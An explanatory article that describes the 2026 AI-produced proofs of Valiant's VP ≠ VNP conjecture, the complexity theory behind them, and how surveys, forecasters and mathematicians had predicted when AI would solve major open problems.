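# The AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP and what they say about automating research

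## Valiant's conjecture and the attempts to prove it, 1979 to 2025

On 23 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. Its competitor OpenAI released another proof about four hours later. AI models wrote both proofs, and because specialists had failed to settle the question for 47 years, many people took the releases as a sign that AI can now carry out research by itself. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, quoted a researcher at Imperial College London as saying that AI can already do research-level work in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that its long-term influence on science deserves careful thought.

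The conjecture concerns how many steps it takes to compute polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3xy built from variables and numbers by adding and multiplying. Valiant asked whether a large, natural collection of polynomials contains some that no short computation can produce. The conjecture centres on two polynomials from linear algebra, the determinant and the permanent.

### The determinant and the permanent

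The permanent of a square matrix, an n × n table of numbers, is a sum of products. Each product multiplies n entries, one from each row, with no two in the same column. The sum includes every possible way of choosing those entries. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products carry a minus sign, namely those for which it takes an odd number of swaps to put the chosen columns in their natural order.

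In the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), there are only two ways to pick one number from each row and column, 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Its permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10 and its determinant is 1·4 − 2·3 = −2. Gil (2026) calculates in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* that the 3 × 3 matrix with the numbers 1 to 9 in order has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

The number of products grows very fast, reaching about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a 20 × 20 matrix. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant without this long sum. It subtracts multiples of one row from another until all entries below the diagonal are zero, then multiplies the entries on the diagonal. The whole procedure takes on the order of n³ operations. It works because subtracting a multiple of one row from another does not change the determinant. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the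 rows (1, 2) and (0, −2), and the determinant is still −2. But the permanent changes from 10 to −2, so elimination cannot be used to compute it.

Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. The fastest known algebraic methods rely on a formula that H. J. Ryser published in 1963, which needs on the order of n²·2ⁿ operations. For a 100 × 100 matrix, elimination finds the determinant in roughly a million steps, while Ryser's formula would need about 10³⁴ for the permanent. A faster method would be useful in practice as well as in theory, because the permanent can be used to count things. If the rows stand for workers and the columns for jobs, with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

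### Circuits, VP and VNP

Proving that no shortcut exists requires a definition of computation. Valiant's theory uses arithmetic circuits. A circuit starts from variables and constants, and each step adds or multiplies two expressions it already has. Its size is the number of operations. A circuit can use an intermediate result any number of times, which can make it much smaller. For example, computing x¹⁶ takes 15 multiplications without reuse but only four with it, by squaring x, squaring the result, and so on.

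A circuit in this model may contain any number as a constant, even one with infinitely many digits, and the circuit may be entirely different for each n. It cannot read a number's digits, or compare two numbers and act on the outcome. It cannot divide either, but this matters little because Volker Strassen found a general way to remove divisions. His method turns Gaussian elimination into a circuit of size about n⁵ (Bürgisser 2024, *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory*), and later methods reduce the size to n⁴.

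VP is the class of families of polynomials, one polynomial for each n, that circuits of polynomial size can compute. "Polynomial size" means that the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The number of variables and the degree must also grow at most polynomially. The limit on degree excludes families such as x raised to the power 2ⁿ, which a circuit can compute in only n steps by repeated squaring. The determinant is in VP.

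VNP is the larger class. A family is in VNP if one can write it as

f(x) = Σ g(x, e), summed over all settings e of m extra variables to 0 or 1,

where g is in VP and m grows at most polynomially in n. Each summand is cheap to compute, but there are 2ᵐ of them. Ryser's formula puts the permanent into exactly this form. Give each column j of the matrix a an extra variable eⱼ, and let eⱼ = 1 mean that one leaves the column out. Then

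per(a) = Σ ∏ⱼ (1 − 2eⱼ) · ∏ᵢ Σⱼ (1 − eⱼ)aᵢⱼ,

where the outer sum runs over all 0-1 settings of e. In words: add up what remains of each row, multiply the row totals, and change the sign once for every column left out. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), keeping both columns gives (1 + 2)(3 + 4) = 21. Leaving out the first gives −(2·4) = −8, leaving out the second gives −(1·3) = −3, and leaving out both gives 0. The total is 10, as before.

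Every family in VP is also in VNP, since one can take m = 0. Valiant conjectured that, over every field, some families in VNP are not in VP. A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the ordinary numbers.

He also proved that the permanent is complete for VNP, meaning that every family in VNP can be obtained from permanents of polynomial size by replacing the matrix entries with variables and constants. This substitution adds no operations, so polynomial-size circuits for the permanent would give polynomial-size circuits for every family in VNP. The conjecture is therefore equivalent to the claim that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits.

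The proof treats a matrix as a network of n points, in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight of an arrow from point i to point j. Each way of covering all the points with separate loops gives a product of the weights on those loops, and the permanent is the sum of these products. If g has a formula of size s (a formula is a circuit that never reuses an intermediate result), then g is the permanent of a network of about s points. The proof must also handle the sum over the extra variables. An extra variable may appear on several arrows, and it must have the same value on all of them. Valiant therefore coupled these arrows with small additional networks, whose weights he chose so that coverings that use some but not all of the coupled arrows cancel out. The final matrix has at most 6s rows. Bürgisser adds that VP and VNP would be equal if similar coupling networks existed for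 the determinant. No such networks exist, because the equations they would have to satisfy have no solution.

One of the weights in Valiant's coupling network is ½, which is why characteristic 2 is an exception. The characteristic of a field is the number of times one has to add 1 to itself to reach 0; for ordinary numbers this never happens, and the characteristic is 0 by convention. In characteristic 2, 1 + 1 = 0, so ½ does not exist. Also, −1 equals 1, so the minus signs in the determinant have no effect, and the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Other polynomials have to take its place, such as the Hamilton cycle polynomial, which keeps only the terms of the permanent whose arrows form a single loop through all n points. Valiant proved this polynomial complete over every field.

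### The relation to P versus NP

The names VP and VNP are modelled on P and NP, with the V for Valiant. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the prize for solving it is a million dollars.

Despite its name, VNP resembles the class #P, in which the task is to count the solutions of an NP problem, more than it resembles NP. Counting solutions can be much harder than finding one. A computer can quickly decide whether there is any way to give all workers different jobs, but Valiant showed that counting the ways is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. This count is the permanent of a matrix of 0s and 1s.

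If VP and VNP were equal, permanents would have small arithmetic circuits. A computer could simulate these circuits, and NP problems would become easy in the sense that for every input length a small logic circuit would solve them. This argument is short over the field with two elements. It is harder over the complex numbers, because the arithmetic circuit may contain constants that no computer can store, and the known way of eliminating them assumes the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. A proof that some NP problems have no small logic circuits, which is a strong form of P ≠ NP, would therefore also prove VP ≠ VNP. This is why, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, complexity theorists had regarded Valiant's conjecture as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

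Nobody knows how to prove the other direction, that VP ≠ VNP implies P ≠ NP. A proof of VP ≠ VNP rules out every short method of computing the permanent that only adds and multiplies. But computers also operate on bits, and as Gil points out, P could now equal NP only if some trick with the bits of the matrix entries computed permanents faster than arithmetic can. No such trick is known for the permanent, but one exists for some other polynomials. Bürgisser's overview gives an example over finite fields, the cut enumerator. It is a sum over all ways of dividing n points into two groups, and the term for each division is the product of xᵢⱼ^(q−1) over all pairs of points that the division separates, where q is the number of elements in the field. In such a field, y^(q−1) is 1 for every nonzero y, so every product is either 0 or 1. It is 1 only when all pairs with xᵢⱼ = 0 stay in the same group,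 so a program can find the sum by counting the clusters that these pairs form. Yet under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size compute the cut enumerator, so a polynomial can lack small arithmetic circuits and still be easy for a computer to evaluate.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another reason in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Every circuit in VP can be rewritten so that its depth, the length of its longest chain of operations, is about (log n)². The logical counterpart of Valiant's conjecture would therefore be that counting problems have no small logic circuits of that depth. This is weaker than the claim people want about NP, and VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this, since arithmetic circuits may be much less powerful than logic circuits. Fortnow compares two similar-looking tasks. Deciding whether any input makes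 a two-layer circuit of ANDs and ORs output "true" is NP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in NP. Deciding whether an arithmetic circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial is easy if one evaluates the circuit at random numbers.

### Bounds for unrestricted circuits

A lower bound is a proof that every circuit for a task needs at least a certain size. Proving Valiant's conjecture requires a superpolynomial lower bound, one that grows faster than n to any fixed power. The proof has to rule out every small circuit, including those that rely on cancellations nobody has thought of, so failing to find one does not establish the bound.

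Hard polynomials are not rare. If the n! terms of the permanent are given the coefficients √1, √2, √3 and so on up to √(n!), a geometric method that Strassen introduced in 1974 can show that no determinant of polynomial size equals the result. But the permanent's own coefficients are all 1, and the method is far too coarse to prove this for such a regular polynomial.

The best lower bounds for unrestricted circuits are still those of Strassen from 1973 and of Walter Baur and Strassen from 1983. Strassen studied circuits that compute the n powers x₁ᵈ, …, xₙᵈ together. Setting each power equal to 1 gives a system of equations with dⁿ complex solutions. A circuit with k multiplications turns this system into one with k quadratic equations and otherwise only linear ones, which has at most 2ᵏ isolated solutions by Bézout's theorem from algebraic geometry. So 2ᵏ must be at least dⁿ, and k must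 be at least n·log₂ d. Baur and Strassen extended this to single polynomials by showing that a circuit for one polynomial can be converted into a circuit for all its partial derivatives that is larger by only a constant factor. The partial derivatives of x₁ᵈ⁺¹ + … + xₙᵈ⁺¹ are the powers xᵢᵈ up to a constant, so computing this sum also needs on the order of n·log d operations.

When d equals n, this bound is n·log n, hardly more than the n − 1 operations that any polynomial depending on n variables requires. Bürgisser wrote in 2024 that, despite intense efforts, these were still the only superlinear lower bounds for unrestricted circuits. The n × n permanent has n² variables, and nobody could prove that it needs even n²·log n operations, let alone a number that grows faster than every power of n.

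Valiant had also restated the problem without mentioning computation. He proved that any polynomial with a formula of size s is the determinant of a matrix with about s rows, whose entries are variables and constants. The question is then how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal the n × n permanent. For n = 2, a 2 × 2 matrix is enough, because changing the sign of one entry turns the permanent into a determinant. In 1913 George Pólya asked whether changing signs would also work for larger n, and Gábor Szegő showed the same year that it does not. In 1961 Marvin Marcus and Henryk Minc proved that, for larger n, no n × n matrix whose entries are linear expressions works. Bruno Grenet found in 2012 that a matrix with 2ⁿ − 1 rows is always enough. For n = 3 this gives 7, and two groups later proved that 7 is the minimum.

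For general n, Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved the best lower bound in 2004, showing that the matrix needs at least n²/2 rows. The second derivatives of the permanent form a table with n² rows and columns, and at some matrices with permanent 0 this table has full rank, n². If the permanent were the determinant of a matrix with m rows, that determinant would also be 0 at these points, and the corresponding table for a determinant has rank at most 2m wherever the determinant is 0. Hence 2m ≥ n². No refinement of this argument could give a bound above n²/2, because a table with n² rows has rank at most n². For n = 100, the minimum number of rows could therefore be anywhere between 5,000 and about 10³⁰. Apart from a small improvement over the real numbers, the quadratic bound stood until a cubic one appeared in October 2026.

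Even a superpolynomial bound of this kind would not have settled the conjecture, because determinants of polynomial size capture a class that may be slightly smaller than VP. Every circuit in VP has an equivalent formula of size n^(c·log n) for some constant c, so the number of rows would have to grow faster than every function of that form to imply VP ≠ VNP.

### Geometric Complexity Theory

In 2001, Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed the most ambitious plan for proving such a bound. Their plan, called Geometric Complexity Theory, was to exploit the symmetries of the determinant. Multiplying a matrix on the left and right by matrices of determinant 1 leaves its determinant unchanged, and the determinant is the only polynomial of its degree with these symmetries, up to a constant factor.

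The plan compares two collections of polynomials. The first contains every polynomial that an invertible linear change of variables can produce from the determinant of an m × m matrix, together with the limits of these polynomials. The second is built in the same way from the n × n permanent, multiplied by a power of one extra variable to raise its degree from n to m. If the permanent could be written as a determinant with m rows, the first collection would contain the second. The plan is to prove that m rows are not enough by showing that it does not.

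Representation theory, the branch of algebra that studies symmetry, provides a possible test. It breaks the polynomial functions on each collection into standard building blocks of different types, each occurring a certain number of times. If the permanent's collection did fit inside the determinant's, no type could occur more often for the permanent than for the determinant, so a single type that does proves a lower bound. Mulmuley and Sohoni suggested looking for the extreme case, a type that occurs for the permanent and never for the determinant. They called this an occurrence obstruction, and the search for one became the main focus of the field.

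The search for occurrence obstructions ended when Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova (2016) proved, in *No occurrence obstructions in geometric complexity theory*, that none exist once m is at least n²⁵. Any type that occurs for the permanent then also occurs for the determinant. A superpolynomial bound requires obstructions for m beyond every power of n, so occurrence obstructions cannot prove one. The proof is perhaps more discouraging than the theorem, because it uses hardly anything about the permanent beyond the extra factor that raises its degree. Any other polynomial of the same degree in the same number of variables would have done as well. The proof uses only one fact about the determinant, which is that its collection contains certain sums of powers. It follows that occurrence obstructions cannot give strong bounds even for the far weaker model in which polynomials are written as sums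 of powers, although simpler methods do give exponential bounds there.

Bürgisser and his co-authors left open the more general test, which compares how often a type occurs, not only whether it does. *On geometric complexity theory* (2019) presents small cases where this comparison separates two collections and occurrence obstructions provably cannot, but it predicts that the comparison will be difficult in the range that matters for the permanent. Five years later, hardly anything was known about how often types occur on the determinant's side. The programme produced some lower bounds elsewhere, such as about 1.5m² for a measure of how hard it is to multiply m × m matrices, where other methods reach about 2m². It gave no bound for the permanent better than the quadratic one, and neither of the proofs of November 2026 uses it.

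### Circuits of small depth

Other researchers studied weaker circuits instead. The problem becomes easy without subtraction. Valiant proved an exponential lower bound for such circuits in 1980, and Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir soon determined the permanent's exact complexity in that model. But good algorithms get much of their speed from cancellation, so these results reveal little about circuits in general. Ran Raz proved a superpolynomial bound for formulas in which the two factors of every product share no variables. His bound holds for the permanent, but also for the determinant, which is in VP. An argument that applies equally to both cannot separate VP from VNP, and this difficulty kept recurring.

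Restricting the depth looked more promising. In this approach, each gate can add or multiply any number of inputs, but the number of layers is limited. In 2008 Manindra Agrawal and V. Vinay showed that studying four-layer circuits is enough to settle Valiant's conjecture, because any small circuit can be converted into a four-layer one with a tolerable increase in size. Sébastien Tavenas later showed that a polynomial-size circuit for the n × n permanent can be converted into a four-layer circuit of size 2^(c√n·log n) for some constant c. Proving that four-layer circuits for the permanent must be larger than this for every constant c would therefore prove the conjecture.

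By 2014 Neeraj Kayal and colleagues had proved a lower bound of 2^(c√n), for some constant c, for four-layer circuits of the relevant kind. This was only a factor of log n in the exponent short of what was needed to prove Valiant's conjecture. But the bound applied to the determinant as well as the permanent, and other researchers later proved that the method behind it cannot separate VP from VNP.

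Four-layer circuits also led Pascal Koiran to ask how many real roots a polynomial in one variable can have if it is a sum of m products, each with k factors of at most t terms. By Descartes' rule of signs, a factor has at most t − 1 positive roots, however high its degree, so a product has at most k(t − 1). It is unclear how many the sum can have. In 2011 Koiran conjectured that the number of real roots is at most some polynomial in m, k and t. If he is right, VP ≠ VNP follows. Irénée Briquel and Bürgisser proved in 2020 that the conjectured bound holds on average when the coefficients are random, which is encouraging but does not prove the conjecture.

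The strongest advance of the period before AI came in 2021, when Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas, in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds Against Low-Depth Algebraic Circuits*, proved the first superpolynomial lower bounds for algebraic circuits of every constant depth, meaning any fixed number of layers. According to *Improved Low-Depth Set-Multilinear Circuit Lower Bounds* (2022), the best earlier bound even for three layers was not quite cubic. Theorists had known strong bounds of this type for logic circuits since the 1980s. Among proofs of separations that everyone believes, Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024), called the 2021 result "the most exciting such result from the past decade".

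The polynomial in their theorem is the top left entry of the product of d matrices of size n × n. Limaye and colleagues first showed that constant-depth circuits for this polynomial must be large if they are set-multilinear, meaning that every product takes at most one variable from each of the d matrices. They then showed how to convert any constant-depth circuit into a set-multilinear one. The conversion multiplies the size by a factor exponential in d, so the argument works only if d is very small, below about log n. For ordinary numbers and fields of large characteristic, this yields a lower bound of n^(d^ε), where ε is a positive number that shrinks quickly as the depth grows. Forbes later extended the result to all fields.

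This result was still far from VP ≠ VNP. With d close to log n, the bound only just exceeds every fixed power of n, whereas the four-layer route requires a bound exponential in √n·log n. The polynomial is also in VP, because a circuit whose depth may grow with d can multiply the matrices one after another in about d·n³ operations. The theorem therefore shows that restricting depth weakens circuits, but leaves open whether the permanent is hard for deep ones. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) still listed a superpolynomial lower bound on the size of determinants for the permanent among the major open problems in computer science.

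### What Lean checks

Both proofs of November 2026 came with a version in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A person or AI writes the theorem as a formal statement and spells out the full argument, and Lean verifies that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. An argument that passes has no gaps, and Aaronson considers the resulting certainty considerably higher than what journals normally require. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what people mean by VP ≠ VNP, so somebody has to read the definitions of circuit, size, VP and VNP in the code. If they allowed circuits only the constants −1, 0 and 1, for example, Lean would still accept a correct proof, but the theorem would be weaker than Valiant's conjecture. For famous theorems there may be an agreed wording to compare with. When Anthropic had its model Claude write a proof of Fermat's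 Last Theorem in Lean, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than reading a proof, which for Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP runs to 324 files and about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. People also still have to work out why the theorem is true, and no mathematician had yet worked through Anthropic's 70-page paper when it was released.

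## When experts expected AI to solve major open problems

From 2016 onwards, AI researchers, professional forecasters and mathematicians gave dates or probabilities for AI solving famous open problems, and most of them expected it to take decades. Their forecasts were usually about the Millennium Prize problems or theorems good enough for a top journal. VP ≠ VNP was not named in the surveys of AI researchers, or in the main forecasting panel and prediction markets on Millennium problems, so these sources show only what people expected for problems of similar rank.

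### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys begins with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues. In May and June 2016, they asked 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones, and 352 replied. There were 32 milestones, each given to a small random group. One was for AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and to come up with those theorems itself. The combined forecast of the 31 people who considered it was a 50% chance within 43.4 years, or by late 2059. Another 45 estimated when AI would match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Their combined answer was 33.8 years, or early 2050.

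Each respondent gave three points, for instance the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve through each person's points and averaged the curves. The dates above are the years in which the average curve reached 50%.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers, about 250 of whom answered each item. Respondents now expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years, or by about 2045. Nearly all the questions were the same as in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the earlier date probably reflects a change of opinion rather than wording. The 2023 list also included solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem, which respondents expected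 to take 27 years, until about 2050. These were the two longest forecasts among 39 tasks. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house (17 years) or research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years) sooner.

A further round in December 2024 drew answers from over 1,000 researchers. Benjamin Todd's review of recent forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), reports that the median date for AI to solve a Millennium-type problem was about 2054. That was four years later than the median from a year earlier.

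OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, 21 months after that last survey. In 2023 the researchers estimated when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A lab that solved the problem in September 2026 had probably met that condition by the autumn of 2025, so by the survey's own standard the forecast failed even sooner.

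Still, a 50% date leaves some chance of an earlier solution. If the chance of success were the same every year and reached 50% after 27 years, it would already be about 7% after three. On the 2023 forecast, an AI solution in 2026 was therefore unlikely but far from impossible. The form of the question also affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, respondents who named years for given probabilities arrived at 17 years, and those who named probabilities for given years arrived at 34. But even if a different form of question had halved the 27 years, the Millennium date would have been 2037. The answers were also somewhat inconsistent. The combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, three years before the date for a Millennium-type problem, although such machines should also be good at mathematics.

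The Putnam forecast looks just as late. In the summer of 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for school pupils, and solving open problems is harder than either contest. The forecast about publishable theorems is harder to judge, because it requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and to think of them itself. The AI results that drew attention in 2026 mostly settled questions that people had posed, often decades earlier, so one can reasonably regard that forecast as still open.

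### The expert panel and the prediction markets

AI researchers know the technology but have no special record as forecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to a mixed group. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from 339 experts and from superforecasters, who were among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered a set of questions between 18 August and 15 September 2025, including one on the Millennium problems. Of the experts, 63 were computer scientists, and the others were economists, industry professionals and policy think tank staff.

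*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%. These forecasts are far more optimistic than those in the surveys, partly because assistance counts, but most panellists still thought it unlikely within five years.

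In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. History suggested a low number, since people had worked on the Millennium problems for roughly a century on average and had solved one of the seven. Scores on mathematical benchmarks were hard to interpret, because a Millennium problem demands deep thought over a very long time. He was moved most by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one. Mayland considered whether this was hype, but he took it fairly seriously and thought the other panellists had given it too little weight.

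Hassabis's estimate pointed to the middle of 2026, which was off by a few months, and a competitor reached the milestone before DeepMind. His estimate was still closer than the median of either group of forecasters, though DeepMind had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic.

Traders on Manifold, where people bet with play money, gave different estimates in two nearly identical markets. In *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, they put the chance that it would happen between 2025 and 2029 at 31% in July 2025. In *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, which had almost the same description, they put it at 55%. The gap is probably partly due to the answer options. The market at 55% had a single answer for 2030 to 2049, while the other divided the years up to 2050 into short periods, and people tend to spread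 their probability over whatever options they see. Both markets were also small enough for a few traders to move the price, and the two prices may come from different days. In both markets, the traders were closer than the researchers who had answered the survey half a year earlier.

### How the wording decides a score

Mayland gave a probability of only 2% for 2027 because he noticed that a solution had to be published before the end of 2025 to count, not because he thought AI was almost certain to fail by then. The panel counts a problem as solved when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. Navier–Stokes was solved in 2026, so the answer for 2027 will be no, as Mayland expected.

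Forecasters often grade such answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at 7%, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". If the proof of September 2026 counts, his score is (1 − 0.07)², or about 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. But Todd belonged to the same panel and was probably answering the question with the Clay rule in it, which depends on what a committee announces. Under that rule his score will be 0.07², or about 0.005, which is nearly perfect even though he underestimated what AI would be able to do.

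The panel's questions for 2030 and 2040 are still open. A solution published in late 2026 could meet the two-year rule by the end of 2028, but the Clay Institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before AI, seven years after Grigori Perelman published his proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. According to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news feed, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that the institute had not decided who would receive the million dollars.

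The forecasting questions also differ in how much human help they allow. For AI to have "substantially assisted", a panel of five specialists would have to agree that its part of the solution was original and important, and that the solution probably could not have existed without the AI. Proofs produced jointly by people and AI can pass this test. The corresponding question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which opened on 1 October, is stricter. It requires an AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. With 17 forecasters, the median date was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of it happening before 2030. With 18 forecasters, the median was August 2035.

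This question was still open in December 2026 too. The Riemann proof had a human co-author. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that people and AI both made crucial contributions to the Navier–Stokes solution, and that there is a dispute about who did what. A strict judge could refuse to count either as independent work, and a journal may take years to review a 166-page proof that Aaronson thought nobody had yet read and understood.

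So under both the panel's terms and Metaculus's, forecasters have to predict how referees and prize committees will behave as well as how AI will progress. A correct proof that Lean has checked might not satisfy either set of terms for several years. The date of the proof is a better measure of what AI can do, and by that measure the median forecasts were too late.

### Mathematicians and the Litt–Besiroglu bet

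Some mathematicians had expected AI to become useful quickly. Terence Tao wrote in 2023 that he expected the AI of 2026, if people used it properly, to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. He was about right on the year but may have underestimated the systems, which by then were writing some proofs with no human co-author.

Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, was more sceptical, and he bet money on his view. In March 2025, he was arguing on social media against claims about AI that he considered exaggerated, and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, offered him a bet. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. Besiroglu would win if the best models of March 2030 could write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*,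 one of the field's leading journals, was publishing in 2025. The AI had to work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and use at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

Besiroglu bet $250 against Litt's $750. At those odds Litt would break even if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding, so he must have thought the chance was lower. He expected AI to be involved in a paper of this quality by 2030, but thought it "quite unlikely" that AI would produce one on its own.

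The gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad that summer did not change Litt's view much. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced in July 2025, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not". He pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He suspected that AI still lacked things it needed for such work, including long-term planning, consistency and suitable training data, though he allowed that some of these obstacles might soon disappear. The proof came 16 months later. Litt was judging what the Olympiad results showed, not predicting a date, so his answer is easier to defend than it now looks, but he clearly did not expect the proof so soon.

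By February 2026 Litt had changed his mind and expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in early August, less than 18 months into the five-year wager, after OpenAI announced that its model Astra had made progress on ten long-standing problems. The *Annals* had not yet accepted any AI-generated paper, and Litt said that AI had still not met the bet's terms but would do so "very soon". The bet's price limit could also have mattered, since Aaronson estimates that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for Navier–Stokes, 150 times what the bet allowed for one paper.

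In an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt explained what he had got wrong when he made the bet. In 2025 the models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any person, and a person with that knowledge would certainly have been doing excellent research. The models were not, so he concluded that they lacked other abilities, which would take a long time to develop. Some of these abilities turned out to be much easier to acquire than he had expected, and others were unnecessary because the models could compensate with what they did better than people.

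Litt had also assumed that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He now considers this definitely false, because the models' best work in August 2026 covered only "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. This makes it risky to judge AI's ability across mathematics from one famous theorem, both for people who expected the theorem late and for those who expected it early. A month later, he wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) that it was hard to imagine such progress continuing for another year, until September 2027, but that he expected it to.

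The mathematician David Bessis came closest on the Riemann hypothesis. In April 2026 he described a "nuclear scenario" in which, a year later, an AI lab would spend a few billion dollars on computing to attack the hypothesis and produce a Lean proof two million lines long. He quotes the passage in *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), which he published on 23 November, the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs. He had meant it as a warning, so that mathematicians could decide in advance how to respond, but they had about seven months instead of the twelve in his scenario.

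### What complexity theorists expected

People who study the limits of computation rarely made dated forecasts about AI, but some wrote down what they thought was out of reach. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow discussed the unproved assumptions that much of his field relies on. One was the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to make the formula true. Trying every setting of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis is, roughly, that no method does substantially better on all versions of the problem. Fortnow thought we could not be fully confident in such assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

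The assumption did survive the near future, lasting more than ten years. In October 2026 the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, and because it is the weaker of the two, this also refuted the strong version. Fortnow was writing about what computer scientists would do, and in 2016 there was little reason to ask what AI would do.

His later remarks are about AI directly, and between 2022 and 2025 he came to expect progress much sooner. In a 2022 article he noted that machine learning still failed at simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers. His "dream task" was for an AI to fill in the details of the informal proofs in one of his research papers and verify them, which he thought was a long way off. In January 2025, after a mathematics conference where much of the talk was about AI, he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) that AI systems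 ought to be able to verify well-written proofs with Lean in the "near future". He expected this to help journals, because referees could then spend their time judging whether a result deserved publication.

Fortnow returned to the 2022 article on 4 November 2026, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). He had pictured AI as an assistant to which a person hands a finished idea, and he wrote that he had failed to imagine that in less than five years AI would find the proofs themselves as well as fill in their details. He added that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but he did predict that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. AI proved VP ≠ VNP 19 days later, and his prediction about P versus NP is still open.

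Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch was more specific about what had surprised him. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) includes a conjecture of Paul Erdős and Pál Turán about sets of positive integers. The conjecture is that if the reciprocals of the numbers in a set add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced sequences (such as 5, 11, 17) of every length. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved this for sequences of three numbers in 2020. Gasarch thought people might one day prove it for four, but that anything longer was out of reach. OpenAI released a proof for every length, with a version in Lean.

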